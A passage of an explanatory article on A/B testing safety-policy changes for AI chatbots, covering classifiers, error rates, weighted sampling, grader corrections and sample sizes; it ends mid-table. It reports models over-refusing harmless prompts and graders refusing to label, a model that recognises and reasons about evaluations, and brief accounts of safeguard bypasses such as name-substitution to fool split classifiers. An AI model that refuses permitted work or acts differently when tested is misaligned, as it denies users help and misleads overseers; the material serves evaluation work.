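# A/B testing of safety policy changes before they reach production AI systems

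## What a safety policy change is and how it can go wrong

An AI system's safety policy is everything that determines whether a request gets an answer, a refusal or a transfer to another model. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude will explain how a vaccine works but refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. For many other questions in virology, computer security or medicine, the right response depends on who is asking and why. Companies change their safety policies often. Anthropic, for example, changed the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model at least three times in the two months after its launch in June 2026.

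Internet companies usually judge a change to a product with an A/B test. The company randomly assigns each user to version A or version B and compares what happens in the two groups. For a safety policy, version A is the current policy and version B is the candidate to replace it. Promotion means applying the candidate to everyone. Because a bad candidate can do damage during the test, companies also use comparisons in which it affects few or no users.

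### Between a request and its answer

A safety policy starts with written rules. Anthropic calls the rules behind its filters a constitution, which lists the kinds of content the system should and should not allow. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

A rule has no effect until something enforces it. Some of the enforcement comes from training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests on its own. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of the safeguards for its model GPT-6 Astra, describes two more layers: classifiers that run during a conversation and offline detection that looks for misuse afterwards.

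A classifier here is a smaller AI system that estimates whether text falls into a forbidden category. An input classifier reads the request, and an output classifier reads the answer. Attackers exploited this separation by telling the model to replace the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words, so that the answer looked innocent on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) responded with a classifier that reads the request and answer together. In the latest version, a check on the model's internal activity that uses very little compute screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier that uses more.

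The classifier produces a score, and the threshold is the score at which the system intervenes. A system prompt is a set of instructions the company puts before every conversation. A fallback sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

On Fable 5, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a user can run into a block over text that somebody else wrote. If a classifier fires, a model from Anthropic's less capable Opus line answers in the same conversation, under a notice that the model has changed. But attempts to extract the model's reasoning are blocked without a fallback, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

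A company can change one of these parts without changing the rest. Fable 5 launched with a biology classifier so broad that it stopped almost every question in the field. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to exempt harmless uses, produced new training data from it and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's own testing.

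Moving a threshold is simpler. Anthropic sets its classifiers to fire on some requests that are probably harmless, so that they are more likely to catch the harmful ones that resemble them. It calls this band the safety margin. For Fable 5, it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, noted a new paragraph on illegal drugs in the system prompt for Fable 5.1. It tells the model to explain overdose signs and dangerous interactions, but to decline to give specific protocols for dosing or timing. Companies also use system prompts to fix problems in a model's behavior. When Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, it largely addressed the problem by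 updating the system prompt on claude.ai. Such a fix reaches only the products that use the updated prompt.

A policy change can also replace the fallback model, which answers flagged requests. At launch, flagged biology requests went to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). They now go to the newer Opus 5, while flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar fallback, in which high-risk traffic to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, went to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. Replacing the fallback model doesn't change which requests are flagged, but it does change the answers people receive. The switch to Opus 5 presumably gives a better answer to a student with a harmless question, and perhaps also to someone with a harmful one.

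### Four outcomes and a million requests

Every request is either harmful or legitimate, and the policy either blocks it or allows it. Two of the four combinations are mistakes. A wrongful block, or false positive, is a legitimate request that the policy refuses or reroutes. A missed harm, or false negative, is a harmful request or answer that the policy lets through. Four rates follow from the counts:

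- Recall is the share of harmful cases that the policy catches.
- The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that it blocks.
- Precision is the share of blocked cases that were in fact harmful.
- The flag rate is the share of all traffic that it blocks, rightly or wrongly.

Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful and the rest are legitimate. The current policy catches 900 of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.3% of the legitimate ones. The candidate policy catches 880 and wrongly blocks 0.1%.

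| | Current policy | Candidate policy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blocked | 900 | 880 |
| Harmful, allowed (missed harm) | 100 | 120 |
| Legitimate, blocked (wrongful block) | 2,997 | 999 |
| Legitimate, allowed | 996,003 | 998,001 |
| All blocked | 3,897 | 1,879 |
| Flag rate | 0.39% | 0.19% |
| Recall | 90% | 88% |
| False-positive rate | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Precision | 23% | 47% |

Promoting the change would result in 1,998 fewer wrongful blocks and 20 more missed harms, or about 100 fewer wrongful blocks for each additional missed harm. Whether that tradeoff is acceptable depends on what the 20 are. Many people would accept it if they are dosing questions about recreational drugs, but few would if they are steps towards a biological weapon. The rates in the table would be the same in both cases.

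The candidate also looks better or worse depending on which rate a company checks. Recall falls by only two points, but the number of missed harms rises by a fifth. Precision doubles, but it does not account for misses. The flag rate is the easiest of the four to measure because a company can count blocks without knowing whether they were correct, but this also makes it the least informative. A policy that blocked 1,879 requests at random would have exactly the candidate's flag rate and would catch about two of the 1,000 harmful requests. The other three rates require a human or machine grader to label cases as harmful or legitimate, and graders make errors too.

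Precision depends on how much of the traffic is harmful as well as on the policy. If only 100 requests in the million were harmful, and each policy kept its recall and false-positive rate, the candidate's precision would drop from 47% to about 8% and the current policy's from 23% to about 3%.

Published flag rates are hard to compare because they may count different things. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards fired in under 5% of sessions, while Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% of queries for their system. This doesn't mean Fable 5's safeguards were a hundred times stricter, because a session can hold many requests. Fable 5's classifiers also covered cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry, whereas the other system was designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

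The meaning of "false positive" also varies. In a post on its cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic sorts requests into four classes: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use such as penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), low-risk dual use, and benign work such as debugging. It expects to allow many low-risk dual-use requests but deliberately blocks a large fraction of them as part of the safety margin. A security analyst who makes one of the blocked requests is wrongly blocked, even though the classifier worked as intended. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced both a wider safety margin and fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, defining false positives as blocked uses that the classifier is not intended to block. Blocks within the safety margin don't count under this definition, so both statements can be true and the analyst may be no better off.

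### Errors in both directions

Unlike the candidate in the million-request example, which loosens the policy, many real changes tighten it, often in a hurry. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could do the same things. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

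Anthropic did not quantify those extra flags in its announcement. In its August announcement on biology, it quantified the fall in fallbacks but wrote only that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful content. Both times, the public learned the size of the improvement but not of the drawback, and a decision on promotion requires both.

The table does not cover every kind of mistake. Fable 5 also had a safeguard against requests for help with developing frontier AI models, and at first users could not see when it was applied. After sharp criticism from AI researchers, Anthropic made it visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff." A comparison that counted only blocks and misses would not have distinguished the hidden version from the visible one.

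### Six designs, from least to most exposure

A company can compare two policies in several ways, which differ in how far the candidate affects real people.

1. With a fixed test set, the company runs both policies on a collection of prompts that it has already labelled. No user is involved.
2. In a replay, it runs the candidate on stored past traffic. Users feel nothing, though the method does use their conversations.
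3. In a shadow run, the candidate judges live traffic as it arrives while only the current policy acts. Cunningham and colleagues obtained their 0.05% flag rate this way in December 2025.
4. In a random release, the company lets a small random share of blocked cases through in order to learn what they were. Some of them may turn out to be harmful.
5. In a randomised live test, chance assigns users or requests to the current or the candidate policy, and both act. This is an A/B test in the strict sense.
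6. In a staged rollout, the candidate governs a growing share of traffic, and the company can withdraw it at any stage.

### Why a fixed test set is not enough

Test sets are cheap, repeatable and safe, and they can hold thousands of examples of an attack that is rare in ordinary use. They can also reveal that a change improves one behaviour while making another worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, reports biology tests in which Astra scored 0.998 for safe handling of severe requests, up from 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's score for avoiding needless refusals of benign requests was 0.978, down from Sol's 0.989, so the shortfall from a perfect score doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. These percentages don't show how many users would be affected, because the prompts are not a sample of what users send. OpenAI warns that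 error rates on its main safety benchmark, which it built from difficult cases, are "not representative of average production traffic".

The mix of cases in a test set can by itself hide the effect of a change. If the two policies from the million-request example were tested on 500 harmful and 500 legitimate requests, the current policy would wrongly block one or two of the legitimate requests, on average, and the candidate one or none. Precision would exceed 99% for both, and the test would not show that the candidate benefits 1,998 people in real traffic. Small samples of real conversations can also hide an effect. In 2025, Anthropic could not distinguish a 0.38-point rise in refusals from chance with a sample of 5,000 conversations.

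A larger test set does not solve the problem if its contents differ from real use. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two classifier systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, the older system refused 0.073% of queries and the newer one 0.038%. Both rates were lower than on the test set, and the older system's was almost twice the newer one's, though the systems guarded different Claude models, which may explain some of the gap.

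Testing a change on prompts that caused trouble in the past can wrongly predict whether misbehaviour will become more or less common. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of forecasting this for kinds of misbehaviour when OpenAI released a new model. One used such prompts. The other replayed stored conversations and had the new model write the next reply. Among misbehaviours whose real frequency changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the replay got the direction right 92% of the time and the test prompts 54%, barely better than chance. The forecasts concerned new models, not new thresholds or filters, but a company that tunes a classifier on old hard cases runs the same risk, since those cases show where the last policy failed.

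Models can also tell a test from real use. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from ordinary traffic. It labelled 98.9–100% of runs in every category of traditional test as evaluations, mostly from obvious cues such as exam-style questions, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but in tests designed to catch misbehaviour, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being evaluated in 1.2–26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in production. The researchers' monitors also judged that such reasoning had affected its decisions more often in these tests than in replayed conversations. The problem most directly affects changes to training and the system prompt, where the main model itself decides whether to refuse.

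## Measuring wrongful blocks and missed harm

In the million-request example, the current policy blocks 3,897 requests and allows 996,103. A small team could read every blocked request within a week and count the 2,997 wrongful blocks, although it could not see what blocked users would have done with an answer. The 100 missed harms are scattered among the allowed requests, about one in every 10,000, so reviewers who read 4,000 of those at random would most likely find none.

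A company can't estimate its rate of wrongful blocks from its rate of missed harm, or the reverse. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 language models with public weights and found almost no correlation (−0.032) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave harmful answers to toxic ones. On one test set, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both. Moving a single threshold trades one error for the other, but retraining a classifier or rewriting a rule can make both better or both worse.

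### What a falling flag rate leaves open

Suppose a faulty update makes the current policy miss all 900 of the harmful requests it used to catch. The flag rate falls by almost a quarter, from 0.39% to 0.30%, but the number of wrongful blocks stays the same. The rate can also fall without any change in policy, for example if biologists tire of refusals and take their questions elsewhere. When Anthropic's biology fallbacks dropped by 85%, most of the lost fallbacks were probably wrongful, given how broad the old classifier was, but the percentage alone doesn't establish that.

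Refusals can also move from one layer of the policy to another. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when Claude Opus 5 was tested on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts and the model itself declined another 6.2%. A log of classifier flags would not include the model's own refusals. If a company loosened the classifier and the model then declined the same requests, the flag rate would fall even though users were still being refused.

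Searching answers for refusal phrases is no substitute for having a grader read them. On a larger pool of prompts, phrase searching gave OpenAI's GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from a grader, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then helps. For Opus 5, phrase searching undercounted refusals, giving a rate of 7.0% compared with the grader's 11.5%.

### Reviewing the disagreements

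A better comparison has four steps:

1. Run both policies on the same cases and sort the cases into four groups: both block, only the current policy blocks, only the candidate blocks, both allow.
2. Have people review every case on which the policies disagree, or a large random sample if there are too many.
3. Draw a sample of the cases that both policies allow, choosing more heavily where a risk score is high.
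4. Reweight the results so that they represent the full traffic.

Disagreements come first because they contain the whole difference between the policies. Where both policies act alike they make the same mistakes, which cancel out:

change in missed harms = (harmful cases only the current policy blocks) − (harmful cases only the candidate blocks)

change in wrongful blocks = (legitimate cases only the candidate blocks) − (legitimate cases only the current policy blocks)

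If the current policy blocks everything the candidate blocks, the two disagree on 2,018 of the million requests. Reviewing only those would reveal the 20 extra missed harms and the 1,998 fewer wrongful blocks. This doesn't work for a new system prompt or fallback model, which can change the answers even where both policies make the same blocking decision, so reviewers also have to compare the answers.

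The disagreements don't reveal whether the 20 extra missed harms come on top of 100 or of 10,000. For that, and for recall, the company needs the sample of cases that both policies allow. The weighted estimate of the total number of missed harms is

M = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

where the sum runs over the reviewed cases that the policy allowed, yᵢ is 1 if case i is harmful and 0 if it is not, and πᵢ is the probability with which the company selected that case for review. A case with a 1 in 500 chance of selection counts as 500 cases. A disagreement counts once if the company reviews them all. Dividing M by the number of requests gives a rate.

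Suppose a risk score puts 10,000 of the 996,103 jointly allowed requests into a high-risk band, and this band contains 80 of the 100 missed harms. The company reviews one in five requests from the band and one in 500 from the rest, about 4,000 in all. Reviewers would find about 16 harmful requests in the band, while a plain random sample of the same size would contain 0.4 on average. Each of the 16 counts five times, which gives an estimate of 80 missed harms in the band.

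The remaining 20 missed harms are in the low-risk group, where the reviewers have about a 4% chance of finding any of them. If they find one, it counts as 500 and the estimate rises to 580. So the estimate is right on average, but usually somewhat too low and occasionally far too high.

Pinterest uses this kind of sampling every day to estimate how many views go to content that violates its policies. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) weight each item by its views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant, which keeps every item eligible. Using the score raised the share of violating items in the samples by a factor of 6 to 11. But relying too heavily on the score can make the estimate less precise. In their simulation, raising the score to the fourth power made the confidence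 interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself.

If the score comes from the classifier under test, the harms that classifier can't recognise will mostly land in the low-risk group, which is sampled at the lowest rate. Using a score from a separate model reduces this problem.

### When the grader is wrong

People can't read a million conversations, so companies use language models for much of the labelling. The labelling model's sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that it labels harmful, and its specificity is the share of legitimate cases that it labels legitimate.

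If a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity reviews a million allowed requests, of which 100 (0.01%) are missed harms, it correctly labels 90 of those 100 as harmful. It also mislabels 0.1% of the legitimate requests, or about 1,000, as harmful. The measured rate is therefore about 0.109%, eleven times the true rate, and 92% of the requests labeled harmful are harmless. If missed harms rose by a fifth, to 120, the measured rate would rise by less than 2%.

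When harm is this rare, false positives matter much more than misses, and Dobi and colleagues therefore write their grader's instructions mainly to reduce them. A standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, removes the bias if both error rates are known. Let θ be the true rate of harm, p the measured rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The measured rate combines correct detections and false alarms:

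p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀), and therefore

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With the numbers above, this is (0.0010899 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.999 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.0000899 / 0.899 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. The denominator, called Youden's J, measures the grader's quality. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) requires it to differ from zero, because a grader with a J of zero is no better than chance.

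The correction works here only because the specificity is exactly right. With the same measured rate, slightly different assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected rate of missed harm |
|---|---|
| 99.89% | −0.001% |
| 99.90% (true value) | 0.010% |
| 99.91% | 0.021% |
| 99.95% | 0.066% |

An error of 0.01 percentage points in specificity either doubles the estimated rate of missed harm or makes it negative. To measure specificity with a standard error that small, a company would need human labels for about 100,000 legitimate cases. When harm is this rare, labeling 100,000 randomly chosen allowed requests and counting the missed harms is a better use of labels than the correction. The sample would contain about ten missed harms, enough to estimate the rate to within about a third.

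*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both of the grader's error rates, and a way to divide the human labels between the two. The formula multiplies the uncertainty about sensitivity by θ², the square of the rate of harm. When harm is rare, θ² is near zero, so nearly all the labels should go to legitimate cases.

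Corrected rates do sometimes fall below zero in practice. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four did so for one catalogue because the specificity was estimated from only three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. A missed-harm rate set to zero this way would mean that the grader is too crude to measure the rate, and a company should not report it as an absence of harm.

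It is cheaper to have people check every case that the grader labels harmful. In the example, they would read about 1,090 cases and confirm 90. That removes the false positives, so the count needs correcting only for the grader's sensitivity, which gives 90 / 0.9 = 100. A company that wrongly assumed a sensitivity of 80% would get 113, which is still usable. This method in effect uses the grader's label as the risk score. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* similarly recommends that, for its scanner for leaked passwords and keys, people review the uncertain and high-impact cases and periodically sample the confident ones.

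Sensitivity can be much lower than 80%. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the automatic check on a food-ordering assistant with a full human review. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged none, while the reviewers confirmed 23 defects. No correction can recover the defect rate when the check flags nothing. In a set of 220 conversations, the model grader behind the check wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but its scoring scheme had no category for most of these problems, and the check ignored its scores. Most of the confirmed defects were mistakes in an order rather than safety failures, but a safety grader could fail the same way if nobody updated its categories after a policy change.

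Comparing two policies avoids this problem if the grader has the same error rates for both, because it then adds the same false positives to each. The difference in measured rates, divided by J, then equals the true difference. But the candidate in the example raises the rate of missed harm by only 0.002 percentage points, so if the grader's specificity were 0.01 percentage points lower on the cases that the candidate allows, it would create a false difference five times as large. Such a drop is quite possible, since the newly allowed cases tend to be borderline.

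*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with one shared set of grader error rates can reverse their ranking. Two models answered the same biology questions, and one was actually 4.8 points more accurate. After the shared correction, the better model appeared to be 22 or 33 points worse, depending on the grader, and the confidence intervals excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's sensitivity and specificity, with intervals, and testing whether its J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) differs between the things being compared.

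### A few human labels to correct many model labels

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels to measure a model grader's average error, then subtracts that error from the grader's estimate. Suppose the grader labels 60% of 100,000 blocked requests as wrongly blocked. People then label a random sample of 1,000 blocked requests from the same traffic and find that 55% were wrongly blocked, while the grader's figure for the same sample is 62%. The grader's figure is seven points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 100,000 requests is 53%.

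The general formula has an extra factor, λ, which sets how much weight the model's labels receive:

estimate = λ × (average model label on the large set) + average of (human label − λ × model label) on the small set

In the example λ is 1. Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader and gives the plain human average. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that for any fixed λ the estimate is unbiased even if the grader is biased. PPI++, a refinement, chooses the λ that gives the least variance, so a poor grader has little effect on the estimate. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ was the only method to get the direction of the gap right, although it put the gap at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

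The grader helps more when its labels correlate more strongly with the human labels. If about half of the blocked requests are wrongful and the grader is right 90% of the time, it removes about 64% of the variance, which is like having almost three times as many human labels. Among allowed requests with 0.01% missed harm, even the grader with 99.9% specificity removes only about 7%. In the high-risk band from the sampling example, where 0.8% of requests are harmful, it would remove 79%, or 37% if its specificity on these harder cases were 99%. The method is therefore useful for measuring wrongful blocks, but for missed harms it is useful only after a risk score has picked out a group of requests where they are more common.

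The human-labelled cases must be a random sample of the traffic being measured, or a sample with known weights. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on the method assumes a fixed sampling plan. A team that chooses its next cases based on earlier results needs one of the newer versions. Lee and colleagues also show that prediction-powered estimates can become biased when the labelled cases come from a different mix of traffic than the rest. The Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid then, provided the grader's error rates stay the same. Labelling new cases for each comparison is therefore safer than reusing an old set.

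### When people disagree about the policy

These corrections treat the human label as the truth, but people and models often disagree about what counts as harm. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models grade the same answers. The two graders' estimates of over-refusal correlated at 0.990, but their estimates of harmful answers correlated at 0.356. In one model's answers to toxic prompts, the first grader found harm in 0.11% and the second in 1.12%. The graders disagreed mostly about answers that gave partial help or came with disclaimers.

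The near-perfect agreement on refusals is limited evidence that graders can reliably identify wrongful blocks in real traffic. The test sets had already labelled each prompt as harmless or toxic, so the graders only had to recognise a refusal. In real traffic, someone must also decide whether the request was legitimate, which is harder.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of model graders gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of answers about drugs and weapons. They attribute disagreement to mistakes in doing the task, ambiguous wording and different values, all of which a majority vote hides. In human labels of 350 conversations, they found that some people had marked a safe answer as unsafe because the user's message was offensive, a mistake that better instructions could fix. Others objected when the model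 changed the subject instead of refusing, and the policy didn't specify whether that was acceptable. Age groups also differed over how a model should handle false claims, and rewording a rule won't settle that.

People disagree less about test items with clear answers. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), two people labelled 200 items meant to be harmless and agreed on 99% of them. On 200 safety items, where they could also choose "borderline", they agreed on 93.5%, and most of the disagreements involved that category.

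A change to the written rules also changes which blocks count as wrongful. If the candidate policy newly permits questions about drug dosing, blocking one is correct under the old rules and wrongful under the new ones. Grading each policy by its own rules would make both look better. The company should grade both policies by the same rules, preferably the new ones, and separately list the cases whose label depends on which rules apply.

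Model graders sometimes refuse to grade. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), a model answered eight of 200 items with a refusal or a suggestion to seek help instead of a label. In *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 was asked to screen genetic sequences and declined 71 of 100 stand-ins for toxins and 18 of 100 benign sequences. A company that dropped such unlabelled cases would lose mostly harmful ones and underestimate missed harm, so people should grade them instead.

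### Appeals, retries and other indirect signals

Users also react to blocks by appealing, complaining, pressing the thumbs-down button, rephrasing the request or leaving. These reactions cost nothing to collect, but users react in the same ways to correct blocks.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how often users leave after a refusal. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse one user's prompt and answer a nearly identical prompt from another. Kireyev used this variation to compare how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer, in two public collections of chatbot conversations. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and traffic with enough data, users were 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal. Raw comparisons can greatly overstate the effect because people who send risky prompts tend to leave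 sooner whatever the answer is. For the model Koala-13b, the raw gap was 21 points, but it shrank to about 3 points and was no longer distinguishable from chance once Kireyev compared similar prompts.

Retries are just as ambiguous, because a nurse with a legitimate question and an attacker may both rephrase after a refusal. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. Jailbreak tactics (tricks for getting around the safeguards) appeared in 17.3% of them, compared with 4.6% of messages after an answer. Ratings don't separate legitimate users from attackers either. Kireyev cites an analysis of about 50,000 user votes between pairs of chatbot answers, in which refusing on ethical grounds cut an answer's win rate from 36% to 8%.

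Only a minority of users appeal or complain. An appeal that a reviewer upholds is good evidence of a wrongful block, but the number of appeals depends on how easy the form is to find. Some users may not notice when the system uses a fallback. GitHub warns against treating a dismissed security alert as a false alarm, because developers also dismiss alerts after fixing the problem or to get on with their work.

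These signals are weaker still for missed harm, since a person who gets the harmful answer they wanted has no reason to complain. Even at Pinterest, where other users can see and report bad content, reports correlated only weakly with measured violations. Indirect signals are probably most useful for choosing which cases to review. A company can sample more of the cases with a retry or a thumbs-down, then reweight the results to correct for the oversampling. The signals then help reviewers find errors, but aren't counted as errors themselves.

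### Weighing the errors and seeing who bears them

A count of errors treats every missed harm alike. One remedy is to give each error a cost and add them up:

total cost = Σ (weight of severity level k × missed harms at level k) + Σ (weight of block type j × wrongful blocks of type j)

If every wrongful block has a weight of 1, the candidate in the million-request example is worth promoting if its 20 extra missed harms have a total weight below 1,998, or an average of about 100 each. Suppose 19 of them are minor, with a weight of 10 each, and one is a serious step towards a weapon, with a weight of 10,000. The total is then 10,190, and the one serious case is enough to rule out the candidate. Wrongful blocks also differ in severity, since refusing a question about the signs of an overdose can do more damage than refusing a request for a crude joke.

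The weights are value judgements, and large weights also magnify chance, so the comparison could depend on whether the sample happens to include a single serious case. GitHub avoided weighing the two errors against each other by setting a limit in advance on how far recall could fall, then choosing the version that removed the most false alarms within that limit. In its offline test, that version removed 95% of them. A company could combine the two approaches by setting a hard limit for the gravest harms and using weights for the rest.

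Averages also don't show who is affected. The candidate wrongly blocks 999 of 999,000 legitimate requests, or 0.1%. If microbiologists sent 10,000 of those requests and received 500 of the blocks, their rate would be 5%, about a hundred times everyone else's. Dobi and colleagues show that one weighted sample can supply estimates for many groups if the company stores each case's group and weight. Small groups will still have wide margins of error unless the company samples them more heavily. The company can identify topic and language from the request itself, but it usually has to get profession from the account or from what the user mentions.

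Al Hasan and Biswas found that false refusal rates differed greatly by topic. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in a test set about social groups, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Groups that appear more often in hostile prompts will have higher overall refusal rates even if a model treats every group alike, so a fair comparison requires separate rates for harmless and toxic prompts. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which false refusals varied even between similar personas assigned to the model in the prompt. There is less evidence about language. Kireyev used only English prompts, as did Al Hasan and Biswas, so their results can't show whether a policy blocks more legitimate requests in Hindi or Arabic.

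### Over-refusal test sets

Several public test sets measure wrongful refusals directly. XSTest, the oldest of those in common use, has 250 safe, human-written prompts, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. Language models generated most of the later sets. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that a model created OR-Bench's prompts by turning toxic words into harmless prompts that seem toxic, and other models then checked them. *No for Some, Yes for Others* puts the full set at about 80,000 prompts. PHTest contains 3,269 prompts that an automated tool generated and GPT-4 checked.

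Recent models make few errors on the older over-refusal test sets, which *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* describes as close to saturated. OR-Bench-Hard still drew refusals from Opus 5 on 23.6% of its prompts, counting both the classifier's blocks and the model's own refusals. A test set can't show an improvement if the model already has a perfect score on it, and the OR-Bench-Hard rate doesn't predict how often the system would refuse ordinary traffic.

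Which model refuses more harmless prompts also depends on the test set. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench, while the European model Teuken refused 4.6%. On XSTest, Llama refused 4.2% and Teuken 11.1%. A company comparing two policies might therefore choose a different one depending on which set it used.

Both sets consist of single prompts that sound alarming, so they are useful for catching a candidate that has started to react to individual words. Many wrongful blocks in real use arise in other ways, such as from a file the user uploaded or a specialist's routine question in a restricted field. To test cases closer to real use, a company can collect the wrongful blocks that its own reviewers have confirmed, with the usual caution about old hard cases.

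## How much traffic a comparison needs, and what rule decides

Even if reviewers label every case correctly, chance can make one policy look better than the other. In a randomised live test, for example, one group may contain more harmful requests. Larger groups reduce the effect of chance, but the size needed depends on how common the error is and how much its rate differs between the policies.

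### The sample-size formula

The company first chooses two probabilities. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of declaring a difference when none exists. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the true error rates under the two policies, and let each group, or arm, contain n requests. The observed difference varies around the true one with a standard error of

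SE = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

At the 5% level, the company declares a difference if the observed one is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed one would fall short half the time, so the power would be only 50%. For 80% power, the true difference has to be 0.842 standard errors larger, or 2.802 in all. Setting the difference between p₁ and p₂ equal to 2.802 × SE and solving for n gives

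n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.802. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, uses the same approximation and offers a simulation for cases where the two models' results are correlated.

In the million-request example, the candidate cuts wrongful blocks from 0.3% to 0.1%:

n = 7.85 × (0.002991 + 0.000999) / 0.002² ≈ 7,800 per arm

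It also raises missed harm from 0.010% to 0.012% of all requests:

n = 7.85 × (0.00009999 + 0.00011999) / 0.00002² ≈ 4.3 million per arm

Even 4.3 million is enough only if reviewers find every miss. An imperfect grader would push the number up.

A test with 7,800 requests per arm would produce about 23 wrongful blocks under the current policy and 8 under the candidate, enough to show a clear improvement. It would also produce about 0.8 missed harms under the current policy and 0.9 under the candidate, too few to show the increase. Even with a million requests per arm, the test would detect that increase only 27% of the time.

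When errors are rare, precision depends on the number of errors in the sample, and requests matter only because they supply errors. To detect a 20% rise, the current policy's arm needs about 430 missed harms, however long they take to accumulate. Larger rises need far fewer. With a starting rate of 0.01%, the formula gives:

| Rise in missed harm | Requests per arm | Missed harms expected under the current policy |
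|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.5 million | 1,650 |
| 20% | 4.3 million | 430 |
| 50% | 785,000 | 78 |
| 100% | 235,000 | 24 |

Rates of disallowed content differ greatly by type of harm. In ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found disallowed sexual content in 110.2 of every 100,000 replies and disallowed content about self-harm in 3.7. Detecting a 20% rise in these rates would take about 390,000 replies per arm for sexual content and 11.7 million for self-harm.

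### Judging the same requests twice

In a replay or a shadow run, both policies judge the same requests, so neither can get an easier batch by luck. Suppose they judge the same million requests and treat the 1,000 harmful ones as follows:

| | Candidate blocks | Candidate allows |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy blocks | 850 | 50 |
| Current policy allows | 30 | 70 |

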